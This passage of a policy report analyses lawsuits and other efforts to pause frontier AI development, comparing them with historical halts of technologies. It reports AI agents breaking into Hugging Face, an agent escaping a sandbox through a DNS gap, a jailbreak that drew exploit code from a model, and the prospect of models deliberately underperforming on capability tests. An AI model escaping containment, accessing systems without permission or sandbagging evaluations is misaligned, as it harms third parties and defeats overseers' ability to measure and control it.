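Platkin says it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. That overstates the law, because companies may sell products that everyone knows are dangerous, such as chainsaws and motorcycles, if the design is reasonable and the warnings are adequate. His better argument is that AI companies lack control over their products and, unlike chainsaw makers, do not fully know what those products will do. The plaintiffs say in the complaint that the companies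 have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, and that their systems are "black boxes" they do not fully understand, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

In the Meta case, Judge Biedscheid worried that an order against one company might simply help its competitors. The nonprofits avoid part of this problem by suing five rivals together. No defendant had answered the complaint a day after it was filed, and Meta declined to comment.

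Some of the same companies also face the opposite accusation. In a separate suit, plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company that stopped under a court order would have a better defense against that claim than one that stopped by agreement with its competitors.

### Standing without a direct injury

Unlike the nine states, the nonprofits need an injury of their own. LASST and the four November plaintiffs all say that AI companies forced them to divert staff or money from other work. The federal Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in the mifepristone case.

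California's highest court is more generous about who can sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), it let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the unfair competition law because the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to one of the insurer's policies. Staff time counted only if it responded to a real threat to the association's mission, and time spent preparing a lawsuit did not count.

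Heat Initiative could argue that it would have spent the time on other threats to children if AI companies had behaved better. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder to argue because campaigning about dangerous AI is its ordinary work, and LASST has a similar difficulty. One plaintiff with standing is usually enough, but the nonprofits may have to show that each of the five companies caused some of the diversion of their time.

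A defendant would gain little by moving such a case to federal court and then challenging the plaintiffs' standing, because a federal judge who found that they lacked standing would have to send the case back to California state court rather than dismiss it.

### Proving a harm that has not happened

California's unfair competition law applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the plaintiffs can sue before a disaster happens. They still have to persuade a judge that a disaster is likely enough to justify an order. American courts have traditionally stopped a nuisance in advance only if harm was highly probable.

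The plaintiffs have two kinds of evidence, and each supports a different court order. The hacking incidents happened and could easily happen again, but a judge could address them by requiring secure test environments. Only the danger of a much larger catastrophe would justify freezing all progress, and the evidence for that danger is mainly forecasts. The plaintiffs connect the two by arguing that companies that could not contain today's agents will not contain stronger ones. This inference is reasonable, but a judge could not use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It is still much better than the collider opponents' argument, since no collider had ever made even a small dangerous black hole.

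When a plaintiff seeks a preliminary injunction in California, enormous harm can make up for a weaker legal case, but the companies would claim enormous losses of their own. A private plaintiff who wins the injunction must also post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The security for a freeze on five of the world's richest AI developers could amount to billions of dollars, which no campaign group could raise. California exempts public bodies from this requirement, and Florida lets a judge excuse the state, so an attorney general is much better placed than a nonprofit to seek an early halt.

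### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofit plaintiffs try to fill the gap in the evidence with statements by the companies' leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

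Florida treats the defendants' public statements as consent to an injunction. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Attorney General Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" his injunction and had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Five days before the motion, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep the models under control.

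Courts will probably admit many of these statements. Hearsay rules normally exclude out-of-court statements, but they make an exception for a party's own words when an opponent uses them. Amodei's estimate is therefore an admission by Anthropic, but not by Google or Meta. The researcher Jacob Coxon had already left OpenAI when he wrote that it was gambling with people's lives, so the exception may not cover his accusation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that nobody may be prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and his statement is more useful against the company.

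An admissible statement can still prove very little. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is a personal judgement about the whole future of AI, including what governments and criminals do with it, and he has no record of past catastrophes to calculate it from. The estimate does not measure how much danger Anthropic's next model would add. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, long before it had a product.

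The warnings are much better evidence of what the companies knew. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe while its leaders believed they did not understand or fully control the technology, Florida has a stronger deception claim. The warnings also make it harder for a company to argue later that it could not have foreseen a loss of control. The comparison with tobacco is only partly helpful, because cigarette makers hid their worst admissions in private memos, while AI executives made theirs in interviews and speeches. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the public had fair warning, although few parents would have heard Altman's remarks at the United Nations.

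Uthmeier's claim of consent is the weakest use of the warnings. An executive who wants every developer to slow down under common rules has not agreed that his company should stop alone while its rivals continue. And if every public warning is used as evidence in court, company lawyers will tell executives and researchers to stop giving them, and outsiders will learn less about the risks.

### Whether a state court can stop training elsewhere

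Most of what Uthmeier wants would apply to ChatGPT's users in Florida or its marketing there. His request about new models is not limited to Florida. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and can train a model in any state with a large enough data centre.

Florida bases its court's power over OpenAI on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state. That supports claims about what ChatGPT did to those users, but a model still in training has no users in Florida. The Supreme Court also held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not impose economic penalties to change what a company lawfully does in other states. Altman, who lives in California, has reserved the argument that a Florida court has no power over him personally.

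States can still influence conduct outside their borders by controlling what people sell inside them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A Florida judge would therefore have a stronger legal basis for barring OpenAI from releasing new models in Florida than for barring it from developing them. If enough large states barred the release of a new model, a company might decide that it was not worth training, but one state alone would be very unlikely to have that effect.

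The nonprofits face less of a problem because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. A court can order a company based in its state to stop doing something anywhere, and can punish it for contempt if it continues in another state. The companies would probably still argue that the order interferes with interstate commerce. In April 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made that argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026).

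Even a valid California order would not bind developers who are not defendants, including every Chinese one. It could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the decision belongs to Congress

Defendants will almost certainly argue that elected officials should decide whether to halt a technology of this importance. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 demanding that only the federal government regulate AI. But a president cannot cancel state law by himself, and Congress, which can, has not yet done so.

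No federal agency has the job of licensing frontier AI, and that gap favours the plaintiffs. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a nuisance suit by several states that wanted to cap power companies' carbon emissions. It held that Congress had displaced the federal common law they relied on by giving the EPA the job of regulating emissions. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath", according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, says his group only wants the court to apply existing law.

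California judges may nevertheless refuse an injunction under the unfair competition law. A doctrine called abstention lets them do so if the case would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's work. An appeals court abstained in 2001, when a hospital district challenged the way a health insurer paid for care. How capable AI should be allowed to become is a far larger policy question. Judge Gillmor thought the debate over the collider belonged in politics, and Judge Biedscheid left infinite scroll to legislators even after finding that Meta was harming children.

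This objection is much weaker against the narrower demands. Judges have always decided whether companies lied to their customers or broke into somebody's property. Whitmer argues there is "nothing magic" about the Hugging Face case and that the anti-hacking law applies equally to incidents at other AI companies.

### Free speech

AI companies have begun to use the First Amendment as a general defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado describes AI systems as instruments of "enlightenment and free expression".

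Whether a restriction survives in court often depends on how closely judges examine it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonable fit, while rational basis review requires little more than a sensible reason. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, SpaceX's AI unit wants strict scrutiny in its appeal against California's law on disclosing training data. The lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, and California and LASST are arguing for rational basis review.

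That case concerns what a company must disclose, so it will not settle whether a court can stop a company from training a model. Plaintiffs will argue that training a model is conduct, like building an engine. Developers will answer that a model's purpose is to produce text and images, and that a ban on the next model resembles the prior restraint in the *Progressive* case. The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 gives the plaintiffs some support, because it upheld a law that could have closed the app in the United States on the grounds that Congress had acted to protect national security and not to suppress users' speech. A freeze meant to prevent hacking and bioweapons could rest on similar reasoning, but the justices gave weight to the judgement of Congress, which has made no such judgement about frontier AI.

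Florida's other demands vary widely in how vulnerable they are to legal challenge. LawAI explains that the government can generally require companies to disclose "purely factual" information under lenient review, which would make a plain warning at login easier to defend. An order forbidding ChatGPT to write "I" would directly control the wording of its answers, so it would be much easier to challenge.

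### Defining and monitoring "more capable"

A defendant can be punished for contempt only if the order is clear enough to follow. Judge Zobel could name the camera models and film that Kodak had to stop making. None of the orders sought against AI companies is that simple:

| Suit | Restriction sought | What a judge would need to define |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | Who approves them, and by what standard |
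| LASST | No knowing access to computers without permission | When a company "knows" what its agents are doing |
| Eight states | No self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Self-improvement, alignment and how to prove it |
| Four nonprofits | No increasingly advanced models | How to measure an advance |

The nonprofits' freeze amounts to a ban on models more capable than current ones. The limit could be based on the computing power used in training, as in California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies know roughly how much computing they have used, and an inspector could check the figure against records of chips and electricity. But engineers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a developer could obey the limit and still make something much more dangerous.

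Test scores measure ability more directly. A judge could forbid any model that beats today's best results on hacking or biology tests. But the company would learn that it had broken the order only after training the model, and it would have a reason to choose easy tests or make the model perform badly on purpose. Existing systems can also improve without new training if their developers give them better tools or more computing time for each answer. A judge would also not want to stop a company from fixing a dangerous flaw just because the fix made the model better at mathematics.

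"Self-improving" is no easier to define. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A ban on all such help would change how every developer works. A narrower ban on research without any human involvement might not restrict anyone, since a company could keep one engineer to approve each step.

Courts can appoint experts to monitor compliance, so a judge need not do the technical work alone. Meta, for example, has accepted an independent auditor for its settlement with the states. A monitor at an AI company would need access to trade secrets and enough skill to recognize a training run that the company had described as something else. Very large runs would be the hardest to hide because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. A cap on the size of new training runs would therefore be the most practical order to enforce, though it would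 miss advances that need less computing power.

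## Pauses, withdrawals and votes on AI outside the courts

Officials and companies have slowed parts of frontier AI development without a court order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their own training. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more slowly, and campaigners have drafted bills and treaties to stop it. Congress has adopted none of these, but some local governments have refused to let companies build data centres.

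### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

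The order was an export control. American rules have long counted giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the Commerce Department could use them against a product that Anthropic ran from American data centres. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The 2018 law under which Commerce controls exports exempts its decisions from most of the kind of court review that defeated the EPA's asbestos ban.

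The government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. It came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could use another model.

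Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that no developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and open procedure for doing so.

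The two sides were already in dispute. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after talks over the military use of its AI, and Anthropic had sued, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. This makes it harder to judge how far security concerns explain the order.

Users lost access within hours. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model answered at 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, but a minute later the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. A ServeTheHome reviewer had to abandon a half-finished software project because the older models were much less accurate at it (*Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most people could still use AI, though with lower quality and less convenience.

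### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

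Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers pre-release access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

This was a true reversal, and it took hours, whereas the EPA had spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban. But it lasted only eighteen days and did not order Anthropic to stop training models. Officials could act quickly and without explanation because they used a national security power that does not require them to build a public case first.

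The episode also gave the government influence over OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". President Trump had signed an order that same month setting up what was meant to be a voluntary framework for advanced AI.

### OpenAI's two pauses

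After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted version and then reviewed each use separately. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules.

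OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider slowdown. The company had suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also introduced monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. If the monitoring raises a serious alarm and staff cannot rule out a violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

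A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it too had paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated training environment. The agent used a gap in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI said that training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, "defined broadly", remained paused. Three days later, in response to Florida's motion, a spokesman said OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney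 general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. He gave no date, and the decision remained with OpenAI.

That same day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had resumed at least some work on its strongest models within about two months.

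### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and both men promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have since received less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

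Amodei went further on 30 November, saying Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable.

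The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer halt, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and can use the results when pretraining starts in January.

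The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, because it slows the loop in which each AI system helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that such a law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself. Nobody has been able to test those assumptions, so the forecasts are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

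METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks every year and still improve faster than it did before.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start pretraining and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing in October, before its shares went on sale. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company's shares closed nearly 16 percent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds,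 which had to buy the stock that day, may account for some of the rise, but investors clearly did not panic.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

Companies had ignored a much simpler request three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

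No major laboratory paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Google was developing its Gemini models by May. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced his AI company, xAI.

The letter asked companies to give up a lead to rivals who might not stop, because of harms that had not yet occurred. In 2026 OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents and was facing lawsuits and angry officials, so securing its systems before the next training run was in its own interest. Its pauses and Anthropic's were also short, and neither company needed a rival's consent to start or end them. These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop part of its work when it has reason to, but they are much weaker evidence that developers would stop for as long as the public might need.

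In a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which required nothing of them.

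In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause or slowdown, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The US and Chinese governments, the obvious ones to coordinate it, were unenthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

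### What polls ask

Polls since 2023 have found majorities for caution, but their size depends on the question. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause. About 69 percent said yes. The research group Rethink Priorities soon worded the question differently and found 51 percent in favour.

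In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This shows strong support for regulation, but not necessarily for stopping development.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about a halt. Of these, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and it did not ask people to weigh safety against cheaper medicine or the prospect of China taking the lead. Few people will say they want unproven superhuman AI if they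 don't have to consider what they might lose by waiting.

All these polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which brought the subject to a much larger audience. Jasmine Sun describes how anger over data centres merged that summer with fear of uncontrolled AI agents (Schneider, Lambert and Sun, *ModelTalk*). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, on the right, both took up the safety argument. Such a broad alliance could influence politicians more than a further ten-point rise in the polls.

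### Bills and treaties

Several bills would let the federal government stop a particular model without banning frontier AI altogether. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme that developers of advanced AI would have to take part in before releasing a model. Those who released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

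Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that the bill does not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules, even if the official in charge at the Commerce Department chose to do nothing. In August other members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

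The November 2026 elections have not yet changed any of this. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that the old one has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within days. The ban would be a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met, although opponents could argue that they might never be.

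Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, want a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. MIRI researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and well below what outside researchers think GPT-4 required in 2022. It would prohibit repeating the training runs behind today's chatbots.

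*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter halt, in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while they agree on safeguards and ways to catch cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. No government has adopted any of these drafts. The Montreal Protocol also began with a convention that required no cuts, but governments had already signed that convention.

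### Local limits on data centres

Local officials can use their existing power over land use to turn down a data centre, without taking a position on superintelligence. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition helped block $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to the research project Data Center Watch.

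These decisions are binding, but only within the town or county that makes them. In August 2025, the council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the developer city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and redesigned the project to use much less water.

Elections can increase the pressure. In November 2025 Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue. The next month Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres. A national limit would be harder to avoid than a local one, since it would slow the growth of the computing power that all American developers share. But a ban on new data centres would be a blunt way to stop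 a dangerous training run, because they also run existing chatbots and store ordinary files, and a company could still train its next model in the data centres it already has.

### The case against a pause

Amodei wants to slow AI down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

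The argument about China is strong against an American pause lasting years. By Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year halt could give up the lead without removing the danger. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few months, and it does not apply to a pause that China joins. Zvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would support a pause if every relevant country took part.

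Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States cannot do it alone within its lead and should pause now to show China that it is serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long safety research needs. Amodei's plan might work if the research takes one year, but if it takes ten, a domestic slowdown of any tolerable length will be too short.

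The benefits are hard to measure, but Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention cures for disease and abundant robotic labour. Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day and sufficiently advanced medicine might save most of them.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 62 million people, or about 0.75 percent of those now alive, would die during a one-year pause. Suppose superintelligence could have prevented every one of those deaths. If only people now alive count, and every death is treated as equal, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations, or who doubts that AI will soon abolish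 death, would accept a much smaller reduction.

A pause on new models also leaves the existing ones in use. Semafor's writer argues that current systems could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier research stopped at once, as long as companies kept building data centres to run them. That reduces the near-term losses from a pause, though it would not help a patient whose cure needs a better model.

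Other critics doubt a pause could work as designed. In the *ModelTalk* discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so a pause would raise the same definition problem as the nonprofits' proposed freeze. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points to the enormous computing infrastructure that inspectors would have to monitor. Developers could also spend a pause improving their methods and then advance in one large jump when it ended. Limiting research as well as training would reduce that problem but require far more intrusive inspections, because researchers can record a promising idea in a notebook.

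## What the cases share, and where frontier AI differs

The table below compares the main cases, including some in which a technology's opponents got little or nothing. The last column rates how easily outsiders could catch someone breaking the rule.

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | Did it last? | Substitutes | Producers | Harm | Detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, US | Smokers, states, Congress | Some advertising | Yes | Few until recently | Four large firms | Visible after decades | Easy |
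| Asbestos, US | Juries, buyers, then the EPA | Nearly all use | Yes | Good for most uses | Dozens | Visible after decades | Fairly easy |
| Meta's apps for teenagers | States | Some features and hours of use | Too early to tell | Rival apps | A handful | Disputed | Depends on age checks and audits |
| Kodak instant cameras | A judge | One company's product | Yes | Polaroid, ordinary cameras | Two | None to the public | Easy |
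| Napster | A judge | One service | Yes, but users moved | Free imitations | One, then many | Lost music sales | Easy, then hard |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists | Two kinds of experiment | Under a year, as planned | Other experiments | Few laboratories | Hypothetical | Hard |
| Modified alfalfa, US | A judge | Nearly all new planting | Nearly four years | Ordinary alfalfa | Two partners | Disputed | Easy |
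| Golden rice, Philippines | An appeals court | Commercial growing | Since 2024 | Ordinary rice | One institute and its partner | Disputed | Fairly easy |
| Gene-edited children | Most countries with a policy | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Yes, with one known breach | Embryo testing | Few capable clinics | Mostly forecast | Hard |
| Hydrogen bomb article | A judge | One article | Six months | Other writers | One magazine | Forecast | Easy for one magazine |
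| French atmospheric tests | World Court, protesters, France itself | Tests in the open air | Yes | Underground tests | One state | Measurable fallout, disputed illness | Easy |
| Large Hadron Collider | Plaintiffs, who lost | Nothing | – | None | One laboratory | Theoretical | Easy |
| Nuclear power, Austria | Voters, then parliament | One finished plant and all later ones | Since 1978 | Hydropower, coal, imports | One plant | Forecast, then Chernobyl | Easy |
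| Nuclear power, Germany | Parliament | All reactors | Since 2023 | Coal, renewables, imports | Four companies | Accidents abroad | Easy |
| Nuclear power, Belgium | Parliament | Five of seven reactors | Repealed in 2025 | Gas, renewables, imports | One main owner | Accidents abroad | Easy |
| CFCs | Treaty members | Nearly all production | Yes, with one large breach | Mostly developed after the treaty | A few large firms | Measured ozone loss | Possible but slow |

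### Patterns and exceptions

Judges stopped one company's product, as with Kodak and Napster, or delayed a product for a few years, as with alfalfa. Lasting halts to a whole technology usually came from legislatures, voters or treaties. Asbestos is a partial exception, because fear of jury verdicts ended most uses long before the EPA banned the rest.

Most of the lasting halts left people with another way to get what they wanted. German households still had electricity without nuclear power, and couples who risk passing on a disease can usually test their embryos instead of editing them. Governments agreed to cut CFCs before the main replacements were on sale, but had good reason to expect them. A substitute can also defeat a halt if it does the same harm, as Napster's free imitators did.

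A dangerous technology is easier to halt or reverse when it has few producers, because people can sue, inspect or negotiate with each one. Asbestos had dozens of producers, but courts also held its buyers liable, so demand fell whoever was selling.

Visible harm made surprisingly little difference to whether a technology was stopped. Cigarettes have killed far more people than anything else in the table and are still on sale, while many countries banned gene-edited children before anyone had made one. Tens of millions of Americans smoked, but nobody's job or habits depended on gene-edited children. Accidents did matter for nuclear power. Chernobyl settled Austrian opinion against it, and Fukushima led Merkel to reverse her policy.

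Outsiders could check compliance with most of the lasting halts fairly easily. The ban on gene-edited children is the main exception, because a clinic could break it in secret.

In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg reached similar conclusions from a mostly different set of cases. He argues that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

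In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls. It failed largely because people could easily copy the code. A 2006 law against online gambling did better because it stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments, so officials did not have to chase every website. Sandberg found that no ban was completely effective. He also found that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because most researchers want funding and prestige and most companies avoid legal risk.

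Frontier AI meets conditions on both of Sandberg's lists, because training is hard to hide but a finished model is as easy to copy as encryption code.

### Two wider surveys of restraint

Maas, who wrote the essay *Paths Untaken*, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. Some actors decided alone, some coordinated with others, and some had restraint imposed on them. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would carry over to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis, so the list is more useful for finding cases to study than for drawing conclusions.

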